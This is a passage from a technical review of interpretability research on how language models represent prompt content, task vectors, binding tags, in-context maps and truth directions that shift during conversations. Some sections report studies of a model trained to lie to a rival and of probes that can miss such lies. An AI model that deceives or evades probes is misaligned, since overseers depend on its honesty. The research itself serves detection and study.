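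Combining interventions can also reduce their benefit. In the paragraph condition, removing the three best heads for promoting the stored answer raised its probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing the ten best raised it only to 0.14. *Llama See, Llama Do*, a 2025 paper on distraction by context, also objects to testing heads one at a time because this misses their interactions. Li and colleagues got better control by selecting heads that had the same effect in every kind of conflict, recording those heads' outputs in one run and adding scaled copies in a second run.

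These results are evidence against each source having its own set of heads, but not against a switch in the residual stream. A head's output depends on the state it receives, so the same head could load either answer depending on what earlier layers have written. Minder proposes this kind of switch for layer 24.

A stronger limit on the switch is that part of the conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge may occur before the last token. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They gave Gemma-3-12B a false written statement about a building's location and identified the building in the question by name or by picture. The model gave the stored answer 2% of the time when the question named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture.

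When a model recalls a fact, the MLPs at the name's tokens normally add stored information about the thing named. When Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from those tokens to the false statement, the models shifted towards the stored answer. Restoring the MLPs' original outputs removed most of that shift, so the statement had evidently been suppressing recall at the name. With pictures, the model takes longer to identify the building, and the suppression comes too late.

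A switch at the last token can only select between answers that are still available there. Minder's −6 setting succeeds, which shows that stored answers often remain available at that token in the models tested, but the study with images used none of those models. The gap between names and pictures also varies by model, and Gemma-3-27B has almost none.

### How certain the stored fact is

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested how a model's certainty about a stored fact affects whether it follows the prompt or that fact, using five models and 450 questions. It measured certainty by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, a proxy for how often the fact appeared in training. In one condition, the prompt contained only a false sentence and the question. In another, the model answered the question, then was shown the false sentence and answered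 again. In a third, run on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence, first for the least viewed third of subjects and then for the most viewed third.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0.0 |
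| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

After committing to an answer, four of the five models abandon it much less often when the subject is well known. Instructions have a larger effect than certainty. When the prompt said to use only the document, the models did so almost every time. The last column has only 33 or 34 questions per group, so the gaps for the first three models amount to three or four answers each.

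Some of the gradient may reflect whether the model knows the fact. Without any document, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata kept the rest in the analysis. In a related condition, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The difference was not significant for the other four models.

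The gradient also does not appear in every model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on false statements about capital cities. Of these, 17 gave the stored answer clearly more often for countries whose names are common in text, but the relation disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on enough data may store even rare facts firmly, or that their frequency measure may not match Qwen's training data. Wording can affect the answer more than frequency does. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed the rate of stored answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

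None of this behaviour rules out a single linear switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the log-odds of the context's answer are 2s + e − m, where s is the switch, e the strength of the context's evidence and m the strength of the stored fact. Let e be 1 and m be 0.5 for an obscure fact and 4 for a famous one. At s = 0, the log-odds are +0.5 and −3, so the model follows the context only for the obscure fact. At s = 2, they are +4.5 and +1, so it follows the context for both. The model's certainty about a fact could also change s itself. Measuring Minder's coordinate on famous and obscure facts without an instruction would test whether it does.

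If certainty acts outside the switch, steering of a fixed strength should fail more often on firmly stored facts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind. Steering could move larger models' answers towards the context on Olympic winners, but it was less effective on world capitals, which those models store more firmly.

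## Relations and tasks defined only in the prompt

Minder and colleagues found a switch that selects between the prompt and stored knowledge, but it doesn't encode the claim that the model then repeats. Researchers have studied how models represent such content in three settings: rules that the prompt shows by example, pairings such as "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Oslo", and familiar words that the prompt gives new neighbours. The pairings provide the best evidence for a linear code that drives behaviour, although this code links paired items by matching tags in a space of several dimensions and has no separate direction for each fact.

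### One direction or several

A direction encodes one number, the projection of the hidden state onto it, while a k-dimensional linear subspace encodes k numbers, the coordinates c₁, …, c_k in the sum c₁u₁ + … + c_k u_k, where the u's are perpendicular unit vectors.

A value along one direction is enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to call a tool, but it is a poor fit for a choice among several items. Suppose a model gives three cities the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A linear read-out can pick out the city at either end, but no single threshold separates the middle one from the other two. With two coordinates, the model can place the cities at the corners of a triangle, where a linear read-out can pick out each one.

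This kind of code is still linear in the sense that the model adds vectors and a probe can read each coordinate. But later layers may use the coordinates jointly, for example by comparing the distance between two points. Then no single coordinate has meaning by itself, which doesn't fit the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Rules shown by example

A prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, early →" shows a task without naming it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the end of the prompt. They shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from correctly paired prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. For each task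 t, they then summed those heads' average outputs ā:

v_t = Σ ā(head, t).

They call v_t a function vector and add it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six tasks including antonyms, plurals and capital cities. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

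| Model | No examples: without / with vector | Shuffled examples: without / with vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 / 57.5 | 39.1 / 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 / 57.1 | 32.5 / 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 / 83.8 | 52.3 / 96.5 |

The vector v doesn't perform the task by itself. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", v would equal both cold − hot and hot − cold, which is possible only if v is zero. Todd and colleagues also found that the effect drops sharply when they add the vector in late layers. They conclude that the vector triggers non-linear computation in the layers that follow.

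In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, published the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reached a similar result by replacing a whole hidden state. They ran a model on examples of a task followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and saved the state at the arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model a new question without examples and replaced the state at its arrow with the saved one. Because the saved state came from the dummy question, it couldn't contain the answer to the new one. Across 18 tasks with one-token answers, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reach with examples, compared with 10–20% without the saved state.

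The saved state can also override examples that are still in the prompt. When the examples showed how to take the last item of a list but the saved state came from prompts about the first item, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. Patching a whole state, as this experiment does, doesn't test linearity. Adding function vectors comes closer, since it leaves the rest of the state in place.

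However, neither set of tasks tests only content that the model could not have learned in training. GPT-J learned antonyms and capital cities in training, and the examples only indicate which task to perform. It answers 39.1% of questions correctly even when every example has a random answer, so a hint at the task is often enough. A function vector is therefore good evidence that the model linearly encodes which learned task to perform, much like the vector for opening a tool call.

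### When one vector is not enough

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (January 2025) proposes that a task vector counts as formed only if the model does about as well with it as with examples, and better than with neither. Todd used only questions the model answered correctly with examples, so the accuracy to match is 100%. GPT-J's 57.5% falls well short, while Llama 2's 83.8% comes closer.

Two later accounts of how the task vector forms suggest where it should fail. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced five tasks in Gemma-2 2B and found that lower layers represent each example separately, using the preceding examples as context, and that the model then combines these representations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

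If that is right, the vector should work well when all the examples follow the same rule. Each singular and plural pair illustrates the same rule, so adding the pairs together reinforces it. A list of invented pairs, such as "blick → 7, dax → 3, wug → 9", has no common rule. The model forms the vector without information about which word the question will ask about, so one vector would have to keep every pair separate. It would be easier to look up the relevant pair once the question is given. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) cites evidence that transformers usually compare the question with the examples directly and rely on a summary of the task only in some cases. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

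### Tags for pairings

Suppose a prompt places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. The model has to record who goes with which country. Its weights can supply Paris as the capital of France, but not the fact that Alice lives there. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching tag to the two members of each pair. For pair number k, with person e and country a, the states are

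person: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

country: f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent the person and the country, and the b terms are the tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose tag matches hers.

A made-up example shows how to test this. Let the third coordinate be the tag, with 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, so that France is (5, 0, 0) and Thailand is (0, 5, 1). Adding (0, 0, 1) to France and subtracting it from Thailand swaps their tags, giving (5, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 0). The first two coordinates still identify each country, but Thailand now has the same tag as Alice, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok.

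Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags, b(1) − b(0), by averaging over 500 contexts, which cancels the particular names and countries. They then swapped the tags in LLaMA-30B. The table shows accuracy against the original pairing, so a value near zero means the model answers with the other person's city.

| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | People's tags swapped | Both swapped |
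|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column is the most convincing, because two swaps should cancel out and they do. If the interventions had only damaged the states, a second one would have done more damage. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above. Feng and Steinhardt changed every layer together, so the result applies to a token's hidden states across all layers and doesn't identify a tag at any one layer.

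They also checked that the tag isn't simply the word's position in the text. They changed the position information that attention uses so that the states moved past each other, and this hardly affected the answers.

The tags occupy a subspace. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original tags with many different points from the plane spanned by two tag differences. Almost any two points worked as tags if they were far enough apart, even points well outside the range the model normally uses. When the two were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would if the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. The model relies on which tags are close to each other, so no direction in the plane means "lives in France" or even "first pair", and the comparison is nonlinear even though the storage is linear. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads make the comparison, because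 attention scores multiply one state by another.

The pairing comes from the prompt, but the model probably learned the tags in training. Feng and Steinhardt took tag differences from other tasks and inserted them into prompts with three people and three capitals, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. Tags from a task about fruit gave 0.80 and tags from one about coloured shapes gave 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own tags. Tags from short biographies, where the attributes are several tokens long, reached only 0.47. The model seems to have a general set of tags that it assigns afresh in each prompt, which would let it represent new facts without a new direction for any of them.

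### Several ways to retrieve a pairing

Models can also bind two items directly, without tags, as Feng and Steinhardt report for one question-answering task. The prevailing view is that models retrieve an item by its group's place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds two other methods. In the lexical mechanism, the model finds the group that contains the name in the question. In the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer it has already found to the answer itself.

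Patching can distinguish the three kinds of signal. For example, suppose a model reads "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Oslo" and has to say where Bo lives. A researcher copies the model's retrieval signal into a run on "Bo lives in Lima, Cy lives in Kyiv, Ed lives in Oslo". A signal for the second group would produce "Kyiv", a signal for the name "Bo" would produce "Lima", and a pointer to Oslo would produce "Oslo". The pointer would fail if Oslo were missing from the new list.

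The additive tags are compatible with the use of several retrieval mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt changed the stored states of the people and countries, while the three mechanisms describe the signal that the model later uses to fetch an answer. To search lexically, the model still has to determine which city belongs to Bo's group, and it could read that from the tags. But because the model uses several mechanisms, a vector that controls retrieval in one prompt may fail in another where the model relies on a different signal. The definitions of the mechanisms also don't specify whether each signal has a linear code.

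### A map learned from a random walk

The third kind of content is a network of relations. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) places sixteen unrelated words on a 4 × 4 grid. (The lead author, Core Francisco Park, is not the Park who formalised the linear representation hypothesis.) A random walk moves from each word to one directly beside, above or below it, producing a prompt such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The prompt never mentions a grid. Llama-3.1-8B must continue with a grid neighbour of the last word, and its score is the total probability it gives to those neighbours.

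Park, Lee and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and applied principal component analysis to the averages. This method finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. Early in the walk, the plot of the first two components shows no grid. After many hundreds of words, the sixteen averages at layer 26 form a recognisable, slightly distorted grid. When the words are arranged in a ring instead, their averages form a ring.

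They measured the change by the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j,

which is low when neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to rise quickly. They take this as a sign that the model learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

One direction can't represent such a map. For example, if four words A, B, C and D form a ring, placing them at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line puts A and D at opposite ends although they are neighbours. The values 1, 0, −1 and 0 keep all neighbours equally close but make B and D identical. A second coordinate with the values 0, 1, 0 and −1 separates B and D and completes the ring. Park, Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if the averages minimise the energy without collapsing onto fewer dimensions, their first two principal components are the standard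 two-dimensional drawing of the graph.

Even two coordinates are too few for a linear read-out of valid next words on the grid. An interior word lies at the average position of its four neighbours, so any linear score for predicting that word has a value at the word's own position equal to its average over the neighbours' positions. The score should be lower at the word's own position, because the walk never repeats a word immediately. Later layers would therefore have to use the map non-linearly or draw on further dimensions.

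When words already have a familiar order, the model represents a new order given in the prompt along other dimensions. Park, Lee and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components of the model's representations still showed the calendar order, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. With enough context, the model still predicted the scrambled neighbours well, so it can behave correctly without the new structure displacing the stored one.

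### Whether the map drives the predictions

In a preliminary causal test, Park, Lee and colleagues moved the last word to another word's place on the map by changing only its first two or three components. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word.

| Graph | No change | Random vector | Two components moved | Three components moved |
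|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 20 | 17 | 61 | 77 |
| Square grid | 17 | 16 | 57 | 68 |
| Hexagonal grid | 7 | 6 | 30 | 42 |

The components clearly affect the predictions, and Park, Lee and colleagues claim only "some" causal role for them. But the test is confounded, because giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" also makes its state more like that of "sand". The model might then base its prediction on what followed "sand" earlier in the prompt, without using any map.

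*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model predicts the next word in the walk with an induction circuit. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the state of the next word. Induction heads then use this information to find where the current word occurred before and raise the probability of the words that followed it. Since every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, any word the circuit recalls is a valid prediction.

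Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B is normally about 0.90. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduces it to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduces it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random leaves it at about 0.85. The map stays clear without the induction heads, even though accuracy more than halves, so a clear map is not sufficient for good predictions. The map does not survive the loss of the previous-token heads.

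Arditi suggests that the map is a by-product of the copying. Each word's state picks up a trace of the word before it, which is always a neighbour, so a word's average state becomes

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i).

Starting from random vectors, a single step of this kind makes the grid appear in the first two components. This happens because mixing makes similarity fall with distance on the grid, even without computing a map. If all the original vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then among the four interior words, adjacent pairs have a cosine of 0.4 after mixing and diagonal pairs have a cosine of 0.1. Words three or more steps apart remain perpendicular.

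Previous-token heads don't explain everything. As Arditi points out, they work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes visible only late. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a more general theory, in which models tend towards representations that change little between neighbours.

There is also evidence that the map contributes to accuracy. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post from March 2026, Ransome removed a three-dimensional subspace containing the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%. The control is weak, because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of a state's squared length. The removal may also have erased information about which word was current, as in the test by Park, Lee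 and colleagues. Still, the result shows that the subspace contains something useful and that the model performs fairly well without it.

Ransome also compared the maps' subspaces across prompts. The subspaces were similar when the prompts had the same words in the same layout, but barely aligned when the layout changed. Feng and Steinhardt found the opposite for tags, which work across tasks. Ransome's result fits Arditi's account, since mixing would build each map from the vectors of whichever words are neighbours.

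### Two maps in one prompt

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the map plays a role alongside induction. They alternated stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring. They recovered both structures, in perpendicular subspaces, when both graphs used the same sixteen words in equal proportion. They reason that an induction circuit would have blended the two structures into one.

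The perpendicularity is weak evidence, because principal components are always perpendicular. Their energy measure doesn't help either, because a better map should lower it, but for the ring it rises from 0.785 early in the prompt to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens. Applying Arditi's mixing formula to the combined graph would show whether simple copying also yields two recognisable structures.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' causal tests compare the average logit of the current word's neighbours on the grid with that of its neighbours on the ring. Copying the last hidden state from a grid prompt into a ring prompt almost fully transfers the preference for grid neighbours in late layers. It also promotes neighbours that never followed the current word in the ring prompt, which they take as evidence against mere recall. But the model may have seen those transitions in the grid prompt, and its induction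 heads could already have retrieved them by the late layer where the state is copied.

Steering is more informative. Adding the mean-difference vector between grid and ring prompts at five times its length closes 45% of the gap between the two preferences. A negative multiple reverses the effect, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels have almost no effect. This supports the existence of a direction that shifts predictions towards one graph or the other. However, the vector is weak compared with the tool-call vector in Qwen3-8B, which closed the whole gap at its normal length. It also has much less effect on the neighbours that the ring prompt never showed.

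### Using the map for another purpose

A model that had learned the grid as knowledge should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They call a representation inert in a context if it can be read there but plays no part in the response.

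They first changed only where the walk appears. When the walk begins the model's own answer, the models reliably continue it with a valid word. When the walk is in the user's message and the model must give the next word in its reply, the models do poorly, although the maps are just as good. This difficulty would be expected of an induction circuit, because the token before the prediction in the reply is an answer marker rather than a word from the grid, so the circuit has no earlier occurrence to look up.

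In the other task, the prompt follows the walk with examples of a rule, which maps each word to the word two steps below it, and then asks about a new word. The best accuracy is about 40%, on the 4 × 4 grid. Even that may not require knowing the layout, because the six examples use twelve of the sixteen words, and a model that picked any word absent from both the examples and the question would be right a third of the time. When Lepori and colleagues instead stated every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75%, so they can infer such a rule when the layout is explicit. The hidden states also reflect the grid less faithfully at the words in the examples than at the same words in the walk. Closed reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps, had some success on these tasks but were not reliable.

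## Directions whose meaning or strength changes with context

A map that a model builds from a random walk applies only to that prompt, but a direction for truth should hold across prompts. The model learned in training that sound can't travel through a vacuum, and nothing a user says changes that fact. If a truth probe gives the opposite reading after a few turns of conversation, either the model's representation has changed or the probe was measuring something other than truth.

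A direction's meaning is stable if a higher projection onto it always indicates the same property, and its strength is stable if the same step along it always has the same effect. Gong's tool-call vector kept its meaning but lost some strength in long customer-service conversations, where it still promoted calls but switched fewer decisions. A change in meaning is more serious for the linear representation hypothesis, because the "truth direction" would then be only a correlation in the prompts used to find it.

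### Measuring factuality during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such directions keep their meaning, mainly using Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions for which "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already written as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't choose.

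They then trained a logistic regression to predict whether an answer is factual. Let φ(q, a) be its score for answer a to question q, with positive scores meaning "factual". The margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)].

In a made-up example, a question asks whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The correct answer, "No", scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the wrong answer as more factual. If both scores fell by 4, to −1 and −6, the question would still add 5, although a probe with its cut-off at zero would classify both answers as not factual. The margin therefore reflects reversals but not shifts that affect both answers equally.

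### Opposite day

In the first test, a short prompt told the model it was opposite day and then showed two questions with wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the sun. A direction trained without preceding conversation separated factual from non-factual answers to new science questions almost perfectly. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the two examples. A direction for ethical answers reversed too, and both results also appeared in Qwen3-14B.

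Lampinen and colleagues suspected that they had found a direction for the answer the situation calls for, which in ordinary chat is the factual one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows why training a probe only on ordinary prompts can't distinguish this prescribed answer from the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The truth and the prescribed answer have the same label on ally prompts, so a probe trained only on those could be detecting either. On rival prompts the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

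Jayabahu used reward to train one version of Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, the probe trained only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, but a probe trained on both ally and rival prompts scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The truth was therefore linearly readable, although the first probe's score could suggest that the model had hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt.

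Lampinen and colleagues made a similar correction. They retrained their regression on data that included opposite-day versions of the questions, labelled according to the facts, so that the new direction had to give the same reading whether or not the prompt reversed the answers. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

### Conversations that reverse answers on their own topic

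They took two conversations that Gemma had not produced and replayed them as though it had. One is a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The generic questions stayed the same in both conversations, and each also had its own, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

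The margin stayed roughly stable for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The table shows the percentage of questions the model itself answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
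| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0.0 |

"Correct" is debatable for questions about a model's consciousness, which is one reason for including the chakras conversation.

The reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the model's replies. When Lampinen and colleagues reused the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the result was similar. The reversal can also be undone quickly. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the topic margin much of the way back, though not above zero.

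Stories had a weaker effect than conversations. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about it barely changed. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still much smaller than that of the conversations. False content in the prompt is therefore not enough to produce the effect seen in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues think it matters that the conversations cast the model in a role, whereas the stories are plainly fiction. The stories also took only one exchange, so the number of turns may account for part of the difference.

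The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The researchers couldn't run the conversation tests on Qwen3-14B because it answered the consciousness questions at chance level even without a conversation. They also chose the layer partly by how well it classified generic questions within these same conversations, which made those questions more likely to appear stable. However, the order of the results was the same at all the later layers they examined.

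### Whether truth changed or the probe read something else

The conversation may change what the model represents as true, at least until the conversation ends. Alternatively, the probe may track a property that usually coincides with truth, such as whether an answer fits the model's current role.

The accuracy figures are consistent with the second reading. After both conversations, the model still answers general questions correctly and gets most of the topic questions wrong, and the sign of the margin follows the same pattern. The conversations therefore don't separate the truth from the answer the model would give. Only the opposite-day prompt separates them, and the robust direction was trained on that prompt.

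Training on opposite day also separates the truth from what the model is supposed to say, but it may not separate the truth from what the speaker seems to believe. A person playing opposite day still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth, while a character who claims divine powers through chakras presumably believes in chakras. A direction that tracks the speaker's beliefs would therefore fit the opposite-day training data but reverse in the chakras conversation. This explanation is close to the role-play account that Lampinen and colleagues prefer, though they didn't test for such a direction.

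Following Jayabahu's approach, one could train a probe on topic questions from several role-play conversations, labelled by what is factually true, and test it on a new conversation. Adding generic questions from those conversations would help much less, because the model would usually answer them factually even in its role. If the new probe recovered the facts, that would mean the model still represents them linearly and the earlier probe missed them.

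Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, but their labels complicate the result. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two datasets, one where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user and one where the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer.

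In the dishonest-person dataset, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because the prompt asks for false ones. Their general direction therefore matches the facts on ordinary statements but the requested answer on this dataset, so it isn't a direction for truth in every context. Steering along it also slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along domain-specific directions improved them.

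Some evidence also supports the first reading. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction and found that this affected the position of a related conclusion along the same direction. A model might use such a direction to infer what follows from the text so far, in which case a conversation that treats Gemma as conscious would shift the representation of "Gemma experiences qualia" along it. But they also found that the probes' outputs often changed with context that shouldn't affect a statement's truth.

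Whether such a change is an error depends on what "true" means. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that repeating a false passage is acceptable if the aim is to be faithful to the passage, but not if it is to be right about the world. The labels in the conversation study are based on what is true of the world.

### Playing a character without believing it

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether playing a role changes what Llama-3.3-70B represents as true, using 15 characters. If it does, the model should start to represent a historical character's beliefs as true when it plays that character. For Darwin, the paper compares false claims he would have accepted, such as that the aether transmits light waves, with false claims on similar topics that he would have rejected. Because both kinds of claim are false, any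 difference in how the model represents them should come from the character.

When a prompt described a character, the model identified itself as that character in every check. For all 15 characters, the probe scored claims the character would have accepted slightly higher than the matched claims, but they didn't move to the true side. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved their scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. The method can detect larger changes, since fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned moved the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

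These results are evidence against the idea that any role changes the representation of truth, and they seem to conflict with the conversation study. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results whether the statement is in the user's message, where the model doesn't have to endorse it, or in the model's own turn, so the statement's placement probably doesn't explain the conflict. They also used a different model, gave it a character description instead of a long conversation, and scored whole statements instead of a "Yes" or "No" answer token. Scoring whole statements after the chakras conversation would show whether the answer token matters.

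*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on plain statements may also work less well in chat. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for this and found that their probe separated true from false statements in chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama, but at chance level at layers 24 to 30. They used layer 56 for the main comparisons.

### Comparing directions across contexts

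Lampinen and colleagues kept one direction fixed throughout each conversation. Training a new probe for each context, to test whether the direction itself rotates, can create differences that aren't in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of a system prompt and trained a separate probe for each, using only ally prompts. On rival prompts, these probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes were perfectly accurate on new ally prompts, so testing on ally prompts alone would not have revealed the problem.

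In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) directly measured how much context rotates a direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, then subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the hidden state for the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer in direction in middle layers, but never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

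It isn't clear that this angle has to do with truth. If a statement is true, both vectors are "support minus refute", and if it is false, both are "refute minus support". Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the result would be the same if every truth label were wrong. The experiment shows that a passage changes how the model represents the choice between supporting and refuting a statement. The prompt triggers this choice, much as it can trigger a tool call.

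A direction can keep its meaning through a long conversation but become less sensitive. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by instructing the models to be at one extreme or the other. From the second turn to the tenth, the probes ranked the two extremes correctly in all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. For interest and impulsivity, the gap between the extremes was smaller than at the first turn.

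### Steering that changes sign

Lampinen and colleagues read their directions at the answer token, which is too late to influence that answer. To test causation, they trained another direction at the preceding token to predict whether the right answer is "Yes". Without a conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes", as expected. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely on questions about consciousness.

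Steering along the same direction can have opposite effects in different contexts. As a made-up example, suppose the later layers compute the score for "Yes" as t × r, where t is the coordinate being steered and r is 1 in ordinary chat and −1 in some roles. Adding 2 to t would raise the score by 2 in ordinary chat and lower it by 2 in those roles, even though a linear probe could read t perfectly in both cases.

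The experiment compares only an empty prompt with the end of a conversation, so it doesn't show when the sign changed. It also uses a different token from the main experiment, so it doesn't establish what the directions in that experiment do. The reversal appeared in only one of the two conversations, so a steering vector tested in one long context may behave differently in another.

### From chat to tool-using episodes

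A change in strength is easier to study with a behaviour whose direction keeps roughly the same effect. In *Present but Rescaled*, the July 2026 comparison of plain chat with tool-using episodes, Pinto summarised the change with the ratio

T = (effect of steering in the episode) / (effect of steering in chat).

The vector reached the final layer at a similar size in both formats. Across three model families, its size in the episode was 0.83 to 1.16 times its size in chat. Its effect on behaviour changed by different amounts in different models, but Pinto measured each ratio at only one steering strength.

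A follow-up, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), measured whole curves of effect against steering strength, and the result undermines the earlier ratio, T. Suppose steering raises a model's refusal rate from 0 to 100%, reaching half its effect at strength 10 in chat and at strength 6 in an episode. At strength 6, the rate might be 10% in chat and 50% in the episode, so T is 5. At strength 20, both rates are near 100%, so T is about 1. The same shift gives very different values of T, and a researcher who tried only strength 20 would miss the shift.

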